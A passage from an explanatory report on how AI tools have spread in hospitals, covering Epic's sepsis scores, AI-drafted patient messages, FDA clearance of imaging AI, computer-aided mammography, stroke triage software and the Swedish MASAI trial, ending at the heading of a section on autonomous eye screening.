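
Hospitals report their own testing, and MedTech Dive notes that they may have overstated it. Still, local testing seems to be growing. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that in 2024, 66% of hospitals with predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy and 53% for bias.

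### The Epic sepsis score

Epic released its first sepsis score in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. They had a reason to want one beyond patient care, because federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. The score worked roughly like this:

1. Every 15 minutes, the software read the latest data on each patient in the emergency department or on a ward.
2. It gave each item a fixed weight and combined the results into a score from 0 to 100. Epic had set the weights in advance, so they did not adapt to the hospital.
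3. If the score passed a threshold chosen by the hospital, the software alerted a nurse or doctor.
4. The clinician decided whether to examine the patient and order tests or antibiotics.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the score on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. According to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, patients had sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the score missed 1,709 of these (67%) while sending alerts for 18% of all stays. That works out to roughly 6,900 stays with an alert, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both missed by a clinician and caught by the score, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

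The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well a score ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis score, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

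Most of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to recognise patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. Antibiotics were also among the score's inputs, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to a hospital, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

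Later studies in other hospitals gave similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 22 outside studies of Epic's scores and pooled the results for the five scores that more than one study had tested:

| Epic score | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
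| Deterioration (unplanned intensive care or death on the ward) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, mostly or entirely the first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Patient will miss an appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration score performed as Epic said it would, but even a score that ranks patients fairly well produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. In a study of seven Yale New Haven hospitals that Patel and colleagues included, 6% of alarms were correct at a threshold that caught half of the deteriorating patients. At a stricter threshold, 14% were correct, but the score caught only a quarter of those patients.

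Epic released a second version of the sepsis score in 2022. It replaces the single set of weights with many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It also uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly twice the share for the first version.

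With the second version, staff would still have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many cases or overload its nurses with alerts. True performance may be somewhat worse than measured, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that then count as evidence of sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the score reduced deaths.

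Hospitals have been slow to replace the first version. In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Michigan used the first version for its alerts until it switched, and its data on the second start in November 2024, three years after its own researchers published their criticism. One likely reason is that the second version takes more work to set up. All four health systems in the study trained it on their own historical data before they turned it on.

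### Generative AI inside the record

Generative AI entered record systems much faster than risk scores had. Using answers from 2,174 hospitals surveyed between April and September 2024, Everson, Nong and Richwine found that 31.5% already had a large language model connected to their record system and another 24.7% planned to have one within a year. Most of the rest had no plans for one.

In the 2025 survey, 61% of hospitals had AI built into their record systems, nearly double the 32% in 2024 and slightly more than the 56% that hospitals' plans had implied. Richwine and colleagues describe a larger jump, from 32% to 77%, but the 77% includes tools that are not connected to the record, which the 2024 question did not cover.

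A hospital's record vendor was one of the strongest predictors of early adoption. In 2024, 48.8% of hospitals on Epic had generative AI in the record, compared with 15.6% on Oracle's system and 14.3% on Meditech's. Major teaching hospitals were about twice as likely to have it as non-teaching hospitals (53.9% compared with 25.9%). Hospitals in multihospital systems were more than twice as likely to have it as independent ones (38.5% compared with 16.3%).

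In 2024, only 6.5% of for-profit hospitals had generative AI in their record systems, compared with 41.1% of nonprofits, but 51.4% of for-profits planned to add it within a year. By 2025, the adjusted gap in adoption was only about six percentage points. This makes it more likely that the low use of scribes in for-profit hospitals, described above, was a delay, perhaps decided by a few head offices, rather than a lasting lack of interest.

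Everson and colleagues also compared adoption with how thoroughly hospitals checked their predictive models. They counted three practices: testing most or all models for accuracy, testing them for bias, and monitoring them after deployment.

| Evaluation practices | Had generative AI in 2024 | Planned it within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 19.4% | 52.3% |
| One | 61.1% | 17.6% | 21.3% |
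| Two | 55.0% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| All three | 40.2% | 40.2% | 19.6% |

Hospitals with all three practices were the least likely to have postponed generative AI indefinitely, but many of them waited a year. Among hospitals that had it or planned to adopt it soon, those with all three practices were 12.1 percentage points less likely to have it already than those with only one, after adjusting for other characteristics (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 19.6). Everson and colleagues suggest that these hospitals could have adopted it earlier but wanted better evidence first. The pattern could also reflect the decisions of a few large chains, since a chain with one policy for all its hospitals appears in the data dozens of times.

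The 2025 survey, unlike the 2024 one, covered what hospitals used generative AI for. Scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals, followed by suggested billing codes at 45% and AI-written messages to patients at 42%. The scribe figure is above the range implied by the Emory count of scribes in Epic's marketplace, so many hospitals probably got their scribes another way, including from their record vendor.

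### Draft replies to patients

Patients can write to their doctors through a portal, a website or app linked to the record. Message volume rose sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high, and many clinicians answer messages after hours. Epic announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies in April 2023, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*. When a message arrives, the software sends it to a large language model, in some versions along with part of the record, such as the doctor's latest assessment. A draft then appears under the message in the clinician's inbox, and the clinician can edit and send it or write a new reply.

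Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, reviewed 23 studies, most of which had people rate drafts outside normal work. Several followed clinicians who had the tool in their real inboxes. The table gives four of these, and a later hospital study from outside the English-speaking world, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*:

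| Clinicians | Share of drafts used | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| 119 nurses, assistants, physicians and other clinicians | 12% | not measured |
| 27 physicians in four specialties | 17.5%, then 35.8% after 17 nurses joined | not measured |
| 162 clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology | 20% | no change in reading or writing time |
| 52 primary care physicians with drafts, 70 without | not reported | longer reading, same reply time, longer replies |
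| Non-English hospital | 58% | faster drafting, slower reading, no net change |

None of these studies found that clinicians spent less time on messages overall. A clinician has to read both the message and the draft, and often has to check the draft against the record. A draft reply is therefore harder to check than a scribe's note, which the doctor can compare with a conversation they have just had. In the group of 27 physicians, only 2.6% of the drafts were sent with little or no editing.

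Checking the AI's drafts matters because, in a simulation with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the unedited drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

Clinicians like the drafts more than one would expect from the time data. In the group of 162, scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly during the pilot, although there was no control group and only 73 people answered the survey. Drafts may spare clinicians the effort of starting a reply or finding a kind tone when they are tired. Nurses were more enthusiastic than doctors, perhaps because they answer more of the routine questions that a model handles well.

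Weak drafts may partly explain the low use. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing the source of each reply. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while two systems run by the researchers' own institution averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The researchers selected the messages and were comparing Epic's product with their institution's, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Still, most hospitals with AI-written messages use only the record vendor's version, which suggests they chose it more for convenience than quality.

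### What bundling speeds up

Bundling very probably speeds up adoption by organisations. After Richwine and colleagues adjusted for size, ownership, finances and membership of a hospital system, hospitals on Epic were still about 20 percentage points more likely than others to use generative AI. Hospitals that used their record vendor's models also reported 2.48 more of the 16 listed uses of AI than AI-using hospitals that did not. Some of that difference arises because each extra supplier tends to add uses. Hospitals using third-party models reported 1.24 more uses, and those using models they had built themselves reported 1.72 more. A survey at one point in time also cannot rule out that hospitals keen on new technology were more likely to choose Epic.

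A tool sold separately from the record system can spread faster than a bundled one, as AI scribes did. Hospitals began to get access to scribes, mostly from outside companies, and to AI draft replies at about the same time, in 2023. Two years later, 73% of hospitals had a scribe and 42% used AI to write messages. Notes probably take up more of a doctor's day than messages do, and scribes can raise billing, so hospitals had more reason to buy one.

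How much AI drafts are used depends on clinicians, who can ignore a draft as easily in Epic as anywhere else. If the hospitals with AI-written messages had given drafts to all their clinicians, and they had used 20% of them, AI would have helped write only about 8% of replies nationally.

When a hospital turns on a feature of its existing software, it may also skip the committee review in which it would usually ask a new vendor how well the product works. A federal rule that took effect in January 2025 partly makes up for this by requiring record vendors to disclose how they validated their predictive tools. But Patel and colleagues found that for three of Epic's scores (sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care), the vendor's figures were higher than outside researchers could reproduce.

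## AI for reading medical images

Most hospitals that use AI to help interpret medical images get it from someone other than their record vendor. Companies have sold these tools for much longer than they have sold AI scribes. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 133 AI devices for radiology that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2019. Yet only around 30% of US radiologists routinely used AI in their work in 2025, according to Issue Number One, a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school.

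Two imaging tools, computer-aided mammography and stroke triage, are exceptions. Both spread quickly, but for partly different reasons, and the evidence for them is very different.

### What the tools do

Imaging AI comes in four main kinds:

- Detection aids mark places on an image that may show disease, such as a possible tumour in a mammogram. The radiologist decides whether each mark is real.
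- Triage tools look for one urgent finding, such as bleeding in the brain. If they find it, they move the scan up the radiologist's queue or alert another doctor.
- Measurement tools calculate something from the image, such as the volume of a tumour, or draw the outline of an organ.
- Report-drafting tools write part of the radiologist's report, often by turning the findings that the radiologist dictates into a summary.

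With nearly all AI tools for reading medical images, a radiologist still reads the whole scan and signs the report. A few autonomous systems read certain images without a radiologist.

### What FDA clearance requires

The FDA's public list of authorised AI devices had 1,430 entries at the end of 2025, 1,094 of them for radiology, according to *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The FDA authorised 1,376 of the 1,430 through a route called 510(k).

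A company that uses the 510(k) route must show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, called the predicate. It does not have to show that patients do better. Once the FDA clears the new device, another company can use it as a predicate. Alshahrani cites earlier research that traced these chains of predicates back and found that many AI devices descend from products without AI.

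The other two routes have stricter requirements. Premarket approval is for high-risk devices and requires evidence that they are safe and effective. The De Novo route is for new kinds of low- to moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Only 40 entries on the list had used it by June 2026, but 22 of those created product categories in which the FDA later cleared another 181 devices.

The FDA authorised 18 AI devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025, and by June 2026 its list had 1,614 entries. Hospitals have fewer products to choose from than that, because each new version of a product can add an entry. After Alshahrani merged the versions, 1,195 devices remained. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging machines with AI built in, so a hospital may acquire AI when it replaces a scanner, even if it didn't set out to buy any.

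Buyers learn little from FDA clearance about whether a tool will help them. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* covers 717 radiology devices with published documents and reports that companies had tested 5% of them prospectively, meaning on new patients as they arrived, and 8% with a human in the loop. Only three of 1,357 cleared AI devices of all kinds had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as death or readmission, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

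FDA review can't be the main reason that radiologists use so little AI, since the FDA's list of authorized AI devices has more than 1,200 radiology entries. The review does take companies time and money, though, and AI scribes didn't have to go through it.

### How many hospitals use imaging AI

The best early figure comes from a summer 2022 survey of 491 US hospitals, described in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology*. Of these hospitals, 44% used AI imaging tools for clinical purposes. About a quarter used tools they knew to be FDA-cleared. The true share was probably higher, because 35% of the AI users did not specify their products' regulatory status.

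Among the hospitals with FDA-cleared tools, 82% had just one or two products, only 26% had tested every tool on images from their own patients, and 23% did no monitoring once a tool was running.

Newer surveys give higher figures, but each covered a different group. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* covers every radiology department in the UK. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) covers US departments that specialise in the brain and spine. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* summarises a survey of members of the Society of Breast Imaging.

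| Source | Who answered | Share using imaging AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Charitable Trusts, 2022 | 491 US hospitals | 44% |
| Royal College of Radiologists, 2024 | UK radiology departments | 69% |
| Royal College of Radiologists, 2025 | UK radiology departments | 75% |
| Wintermark and colleagues, 2026 | US neuroradiology departments | 81% |
| AuntMinnie, 2026 | 215 US breast radiologists | 47%, for detecting breast cancer |

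The UK and neuroradiology figures measure adoption by organisations, so a department with one stroke tool counts the same as one with ten tools. That helps explain how 75% of UK departments can have AI while only about 30% of US radiologists use it routinely. In a 2024 survey of US health systems, 90% had deployed imaging AI somewhere, but only 19% reported a high degree of success with AI for diagnosis.

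### What Medicare has paid

In the Pew survey, the barrier hospitals named most often was high cost and the need to earn it back. Medicare's payment records may explain their concern. Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* reports on a study of claims that radiologists submitted from 2018 to 2023 for 23 AI services sold as online software. Medicare paid $8 million and denied claims worth $16.4 million.

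Medicare accepted 39,535 of 83,392 claims for AI imaging services (47%), but 35,845 of the accepted claims, worth $7.8 million, were for CT-derived fractional flow reserve. This software uses a heart scan to estimate how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. Radiologists earned about $200,000 in six years from all the other services combined.

Most of the denials came in the last year:

| Period | Claims submitted | Claims accepted | Share accepted |
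|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,507 | 424 | 28% |
| 2019 to 2022 | 28,299 | 22,097 | 78% |
| 2023 | 53,586 | 17,014 | 32% |

Radiologists submitted more claims for AI in 2023 than in the previous five years combined, and Medicare rejected two thirds of them. The researchers could not tell why from the data. Their study also leaves out AI built into scanners and AI that hospitals pay for from their own budgets, which may well be most of the AI in use. The figures therefore indicate fairly well how seldom radiologists could bill for AI, but are a poor guide to how much they use.

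Unlike most imaging AI, the heart software produces a number no radiologist could get by looking at the scan. The result can also spare the patient an invasive test in which a doctor threads a wire into the artery. Insurers have more reason to pay for that than for a second opinion on a scan that a radiologist has already been paid to read.

### Computer-aided mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms (breast X-rays) was the first detection aid to reach most of its market, and Medicare once paid for its use. The radiologist read the mammogram, then switched on the software's marks, looked again at each marked spot and made a final decision.

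The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998 and Medicare began covering it in 2002, according to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*. In a 2010 study of billing records, Rao and colleagues found that radiologists were using CAD on 74% of Medicare screening mammograms by 2008. Some sources give a figure of 92% for 2016, but that is probably the share of screening facilities that had the software, not the share of mammograms.

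Two large American studies then compared mammograms read with and without CAD. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) used data from 1998 to 2002 from 43 facilities, seven of which began using CAD during that time. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) used data from 2003 to 2009 from 66 facilities. In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist flagged, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared.

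| | Fenton and colleagues | Lehman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 429,345 | 625,625 |
| Sensitivity without CAD | 80.4% | 87.3% |
| Sensitivity with CAD | 84.0% | 85.3% |
| Specificity without CAD | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| Specificity with CAD | 87.2% | 91.6% |

In the first study, the gain in sensitivity could easily have been due to chance, but the loss of specificity was real, and biopsies rose by about 20%. In the second, CAD made no difference to overall accuracy. Lehman and colleagues found that radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD detected a smaller share of cancers when they used it.

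Neither study was randomised, and facilities that bought CAD may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Still, they found no benefit in about a million mammograms, so any benefit must have been small.

Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) remained high for years after the 2007 results appeared in a leading medical journal. The obvious explanation is payment. Clinics earned a little more on each mammogram when they used CAD, and they performed so many that the purchase soon paid for itself. Radiologists also had to change little, since they still made the decision and signed the report. It is hard to say how much of the spread came from the payment alone, because no comparable country introduced CAD at the same time without one. Still, the episode is strong evidence that a medical AI tool can reach most of its market without good proof of benefit.

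### Stroke triage

In the most disabling type of stroke, a clot blocks one of the large arteries of the brain. A specialist can often remove the clot by threading a thin tube up through an artery, a procedure called thrombectomy. NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that each 20-minute delay reduces the chance of full recovery by about 1%.

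Nearly three quarters of stroke patients in England first go to their nearest hospital, which usually cannot perform a thrombectomy and often has no specialist in brain imaging. Stroke software works in the gap between the scan and the decision to transfer the patient:

1. Staff take a CT scan of the patient's head, and often a second one with dye that shows the arteries.
2. The scanner sends the images to the software. In some hospitals a doctor has to send them by hand.
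3. The software looks for a blocked large artery and estimates how much of the brain is already damaged.
4. If it suspects a blockage, it sends an alert and the images to the phones of the stroke team, including the team at the specialist hospital.
5. A specialist looks at the images, decides whether the patient should have a thrombectomy, and arranges the ambulance.

The alert goes to the doctors who have to act on it, and a specialist can check it by looking at the image of the artery on a phone. A radiologist still reads the full scan, but nobody has to wait for the report.

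The evidence that AI for detecting blocked arteries in stroke patients saves time is better than the evidence for most imaging AI. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* reports a trial that introduced the software at four specialist centres in Houston in a random order during 2021 and early 2022. Among the 443 patients who had a thrombectomy, the software cut the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by about 11 minutes. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* reports that the time from scan to procedure at a specialist hospital in Sweden fell from 47 minutes to about 35 after the software was introduced, although that comparison had no control group.

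The gain may be larger in hospitals that have to send patients elsewhere. Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, studied 26 English hospitals that adopted Brainomix's stroke software between 2020 and 2022. Among patients transferred for a thrombectomy, the median time at the first hospital was 128 minutes when doctors used the software and 192 minutes when they did not.

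The thrombectomy rate at these 26 hospitals doubled, from 2.3% to 4.6% of stroke patients. At the 81 other hospitals in England it rose from 1.6% to 2.6%. By the end of the study, 56 of those 81 had some kind of stroke AI, although NHS England describes the whole group as not using the technology. Having AI in the comparison group would make the software look less effective than it is. Other biases have the opposite effect. The 26 hospitals were not chosen at random, and doctors tended to use the software on patients with more severe strokes and better prior health, who are better candidates for a thrombectomy. Four of the researchers work for Brainomix, though people outside the company did the analysis. The software probably increases thrombectomies, but by less than the doubling suggests.

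### How stroke triage spread in the US and England

The FDA authorised the first stroke triage product, Viz.ai's, in February 2018. Hospitals had no extra payment for using it until September 2020, when Medicare granted it a new technology add-on payment, a temporary supplement for costly new treatments. This was Medicare's first such payment for AI software, and the American College of Radiology's *CMS' New Technology Add-On Payment Ruling* puts its value at up to $1,040 per use for three years. Before then, most imaging AI companies had to sell on efficiency and "optimistic estimates of clinical benefit", according to the College's *A New Era*.

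Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for each inpatient stay, and it paid the supplement for stroke AI only if the stay cost more than that amount. Even so, use rose quickly. AuntMinnie's *Reimbursement drives adoption of AI software for stroke* reports figures from Vizient, a company that negotiates purchases for many US hospitals. The number of member hospitals billing for stroke AI rose from 63 in the last quarter of 2020 to 130 in the second quarter of 2021, and billed uses rose from 1,797 to 4,811.

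Vizient attributes the rise to the payment. But some of the rise may only reflect a change in billing, because these figures count a billing code, and hospitals that already had the software had no reason to enter the code until it brought in money. Competition also helped, since four more companies had FDA clearance by the end of 2020. Hospitals that find more blocked arteries also perform more thrombectomies, which bring in additional revenue.

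Growth in the US did not continue at that pace. Among Medicare inpatients whose strokes needed clot-dissolving treatment, use of stroke AI peaked at 21% in 2022, according to AuntMinnie. The study covered 2,116 stroke episodes at 1,076 hospitals (Iversen, 2026, *Hospital resources, not patient factors, drive stroke AI adoption*). Specialist stroke centres and hospitals with at least 1,000 beds were the most likely to use it. So the hospitals that already had the most expertise adopted first, and small hospitals, which stood to gain the most, adopted later or not at all. The 21% is based on billing codes, so it misses any hospital that used the software without claiming for it.

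England adopted stroke AI faster, and without a payment per use. At the end of February 2020, 5 of the 107 hospitals that admit stroke patients had stroke AI. Three years later, 82 did, including the 26 in the study. The government's AI in Health and Care Award funded the programme at those 26. By the summer of 2024, NHS England had extended AI decision support to every stroke centre.

| | Early figure | Later figure |
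|---|---|---|
| English stroke hospitals with the software | 5% (February 2020) | 77% (February 2023), then all (summer 2024) |
| Vizient members billing for it | 63 (late 2020) | 130 (mid-2021) |
| US Medicare stroke patients on whom hospitals billed for it | not reported | 21% at the 2022 peak |

In England, central funding seems to have taken the place of the American supplement. National guidelines in both countries also recommend stroke AI, but only England had a single health service that could put it in every hospital. Even after the 26 English hospitals had the software, their doctors used it on only 54% of stroke patients. Nagaratnam and colleagues suspect that use was lower where doctors had to send the scans by hand.

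US hospitals seem to have kept the software after the three-year payment supplement ended. Wintermark and colleagues found that stroke was still the main use of AI in neuroradiology departments in 2026. A temporary payment may be enough to establish a tool if the doctors who use the tool want to keep it.

### Why most other tools spread slowly

A stroke alert addresses the question that the stroke team has to settle immediately, while most detection aids cover only a small part of what a radiologist has to check. A radiologist reading a chest CT still has to look at the lungs, heart, bones, blood vessels and everything else in the scan, even with software that finds lung nodules perfectly.

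Software that reads medical images adds alerts for radiologists to check. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 scans contain a finding, and that the software catches 9 of them but also flags 10% of the scans without it. The radiologist then has 108 flags to check, 99 of them false, and must still read all 1,000 scans in full. The software helps only with those of the 9 that the radiologist would have missed, and there may be just one of these or none.

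Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage algorithms "can slow radiology down" in some ways because radiologists have to sort true detections from false ones. Andrew Moriarity, a Michigan radiologist and self-described AI optimist, told Issue Number One, "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI."

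Surveys mostly find that AI has done little or nothing to reduce radiologists' workloads. In an older European survey of radiologists who used AI, 70% saw no reduction (European Society of Radiology, *Survey of ESR members looks at radiologists' practical experience with AI*). Wintermark and colleagues found a minimal effect on workload in US neuroradiology, and the Royal College of Radiologists concluded from its 2025 census that AI was not yet reducing radiologists' workloads overall.

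People who haven't used the tools expect more from them than users report. Among the breast radiologists, 59% of those without AI expected it to reduce the number of women called back for further tests, but only 35% of those with AI said that it had. For reduced burnout, the figures were 56% and 29%. This gap is a bad sign for adoption, because a radiologist who asks a colleague about the software may hear a lukewarm answer, whereas users of AI scribes were enthusiastic about them.

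Buying imaging AI also takes a lot of work. Of the 740 companies on the FDA's list, 502 have a single device. A hospital that wants help with ten findings could face ten contracts and ten security reviews, unless it buys through a supplier that bundles other companies' products. Each tool must also connect to the system radiologists use to view images. The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM, 2026) surveyed 93 US imaging managers and found that 35% ran AI through that system and that cost was the leading barrier. Cost was also the leading barrier among breast radiologists, at 53%.

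Payment explains much of why some imaging AI tools spread, but others have spread without a separate payment when they reduced doctors' work. MedScout, which sells market data to medical companies, overstated the role of payment when it concluded that reimbursement determines which tools become widely used (Imaging Technology News, *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook*, 2026).

The clearest example is radiotherapy planning. Before a cancer patient has radiotherapy, an oncologist outlines the tumour and the nearby organs on a scan so that the beam hits the tumour and misses the organs. AI can draw these outlines for the oncologist to check and correct. In 2025, 81% of UK cancer centres used AI for this, and 76% of those said that it reduced their workload. By contrast, the most common use of AI in UK radiology departments, at 58%, was to point out features of interest on scans.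 An outline is easy to check by eye, and the AI saves the oncologist the chore of drawing it. A tool that points out features does not replace any of the radiologist's work, because the radiologist must still examine the scan.

Some groups of radiologists do report large gains from image-reading AI. Antonopoulos, writing for the Radiological Society of North America, describes a network of 20 centres where 91% of radiologists had used AI. Reports came back 33% faster for X-rays of injuries and 16% faster for knee scans. The network's radiologists used AI most on bones and joints. With an injury, the radiologist often only has to decide whether a bone is broken, so software that finds fractures covers most of the decision. That may be why AI saves time there and not on a chest CT.

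### What juries might make of an AI alert

Detection aids may also affect a radiologist's malpractice risk. Over 38% of US radiologists in a 2024 survey had been sued for malpractice, a higher rate than in most other specialties. If software flags a bleed and the radiologist dismisses the warning, the patient's lawyer can cite the record of it.

Researchers have tested how jurors might react. In 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published an experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in which 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied at random what participants learned about AI. In the brain bleed case, these shares sided with the patient:

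| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist did not | 72.9% |

In a 2026 experiment published in *Nature Health*, mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. About three quarters of the jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI result already available, compared with about half when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI result.

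Radiologists can protect themselves by reading each scan twice, but that uses up the time AI is supposed to save. A hospital that bought AI for speed would want a single reading, which leaves the radiologist more exposed.

The experiments used short written cases, and the participants did not deliberate or hear expert witnesses. Real juries might react less strongly, and most malpractice claims never reach one. It is unclear whether fear of such verdicts has stopped anyone from using AI. In surveys, radiologists put cost, accuracy and workflow ahead of liability, though some surveys did not offer liability as an answer. The experiments do suggest that detection aids differ from scribes, because a detection aid creates new evidence of what the radiologist should have noticed, while a scribe's mistakes fall under a responsibility the doctor already had.

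### The Swedish mammography trial

Modern detection software is much better than the CAD of the 2000s, and the strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial. Between 2021 and 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on the higher-risk images.

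| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |

AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. The most important result is in the third row, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are mostly ones that radiologists missed or that grew quickly, so a fall in their number is better evidence that the extra detections mattered. The fall was about 12% and could have been chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse, and it did.

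The trial tested one AI product in one region, and most of the radiologists were experienced, so other screening programmes may see smaller gains. Still, it is far better evidence than there was for CAD when it came to be used on most American mammograms.

How fast breast AI spreads depends partly on how a country reads mammograms. In Sweden, AI replaced most of the second readings, so it saved labour the health service was paying for. In the US, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove. An American clinic using AI would find more cancers but would not save staff time, and it would have to pay for the software. That fits with cost being the top barrier for American breast radiologists.

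### Demand for radiologists and draft reports

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, health systems don't have enough radiologists. The UK needs 2,300 more clinical radiologists to meet current demand, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. In the US, the ageing population needs more scans, since people over 65 have at least twice as many as everyone else. Emergency doctors there also sometimes order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits.

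A shortage of radiologists should make hospitals want AI more. MedScout found that the shortage is pushing them to buy AI to add capacity, not to replace radiologists. Adding capacity requires tools that save time, which most detection aids haven't done. A shortage may therefore favour imaging AI other than detection aids.

Report drafting is the use of AI in radiology most likely to spread fast. Only 11% of UK radiology departments used AI for it in 2025, but 24% of those said that it reduced workload, the highest share for any use of AI in radiology, though far below the 76% for radiotherapy outlines. A drafting tool resembles an AI scribe in three ways. It takes over typing that the radiologist would otherwise do, it applies to almost every scan, and the radiologist has just looked at the images and can check the text against them. This check is weaker if the software drafts the findings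 from the image itself, because the radiologist may then tend to look for what the draft mentions.

In November 2026, the US company Rad AI announced that health systems and radiology groups that had chosen its reporting products would account for 20% of the US market, or more than 80 million examinations a year (*Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). This is a vendor's projection based on customers, some of whom may not have installed the product yet, and it does not measure how often radiologists will keep the AI's text. If even half of the projected volume proves right, report drafting will have reached more American scans in a few years than most detection aids have since the FDA began clearing them.

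## AI that screens or prescribes without a doctor

In nearly all the uses of AI described so far, a doctor still signs the result, but an autonomous system's output takes effect without a professional approving each case. The longest-running example in American medicine is software that has screened people with diabetes for eye disease since 2018. In Utah, companies began testing AI prescribing in January 2026 under an agreement to phase out doctors' approval of each prescription.

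### An eye test without an eye doctor

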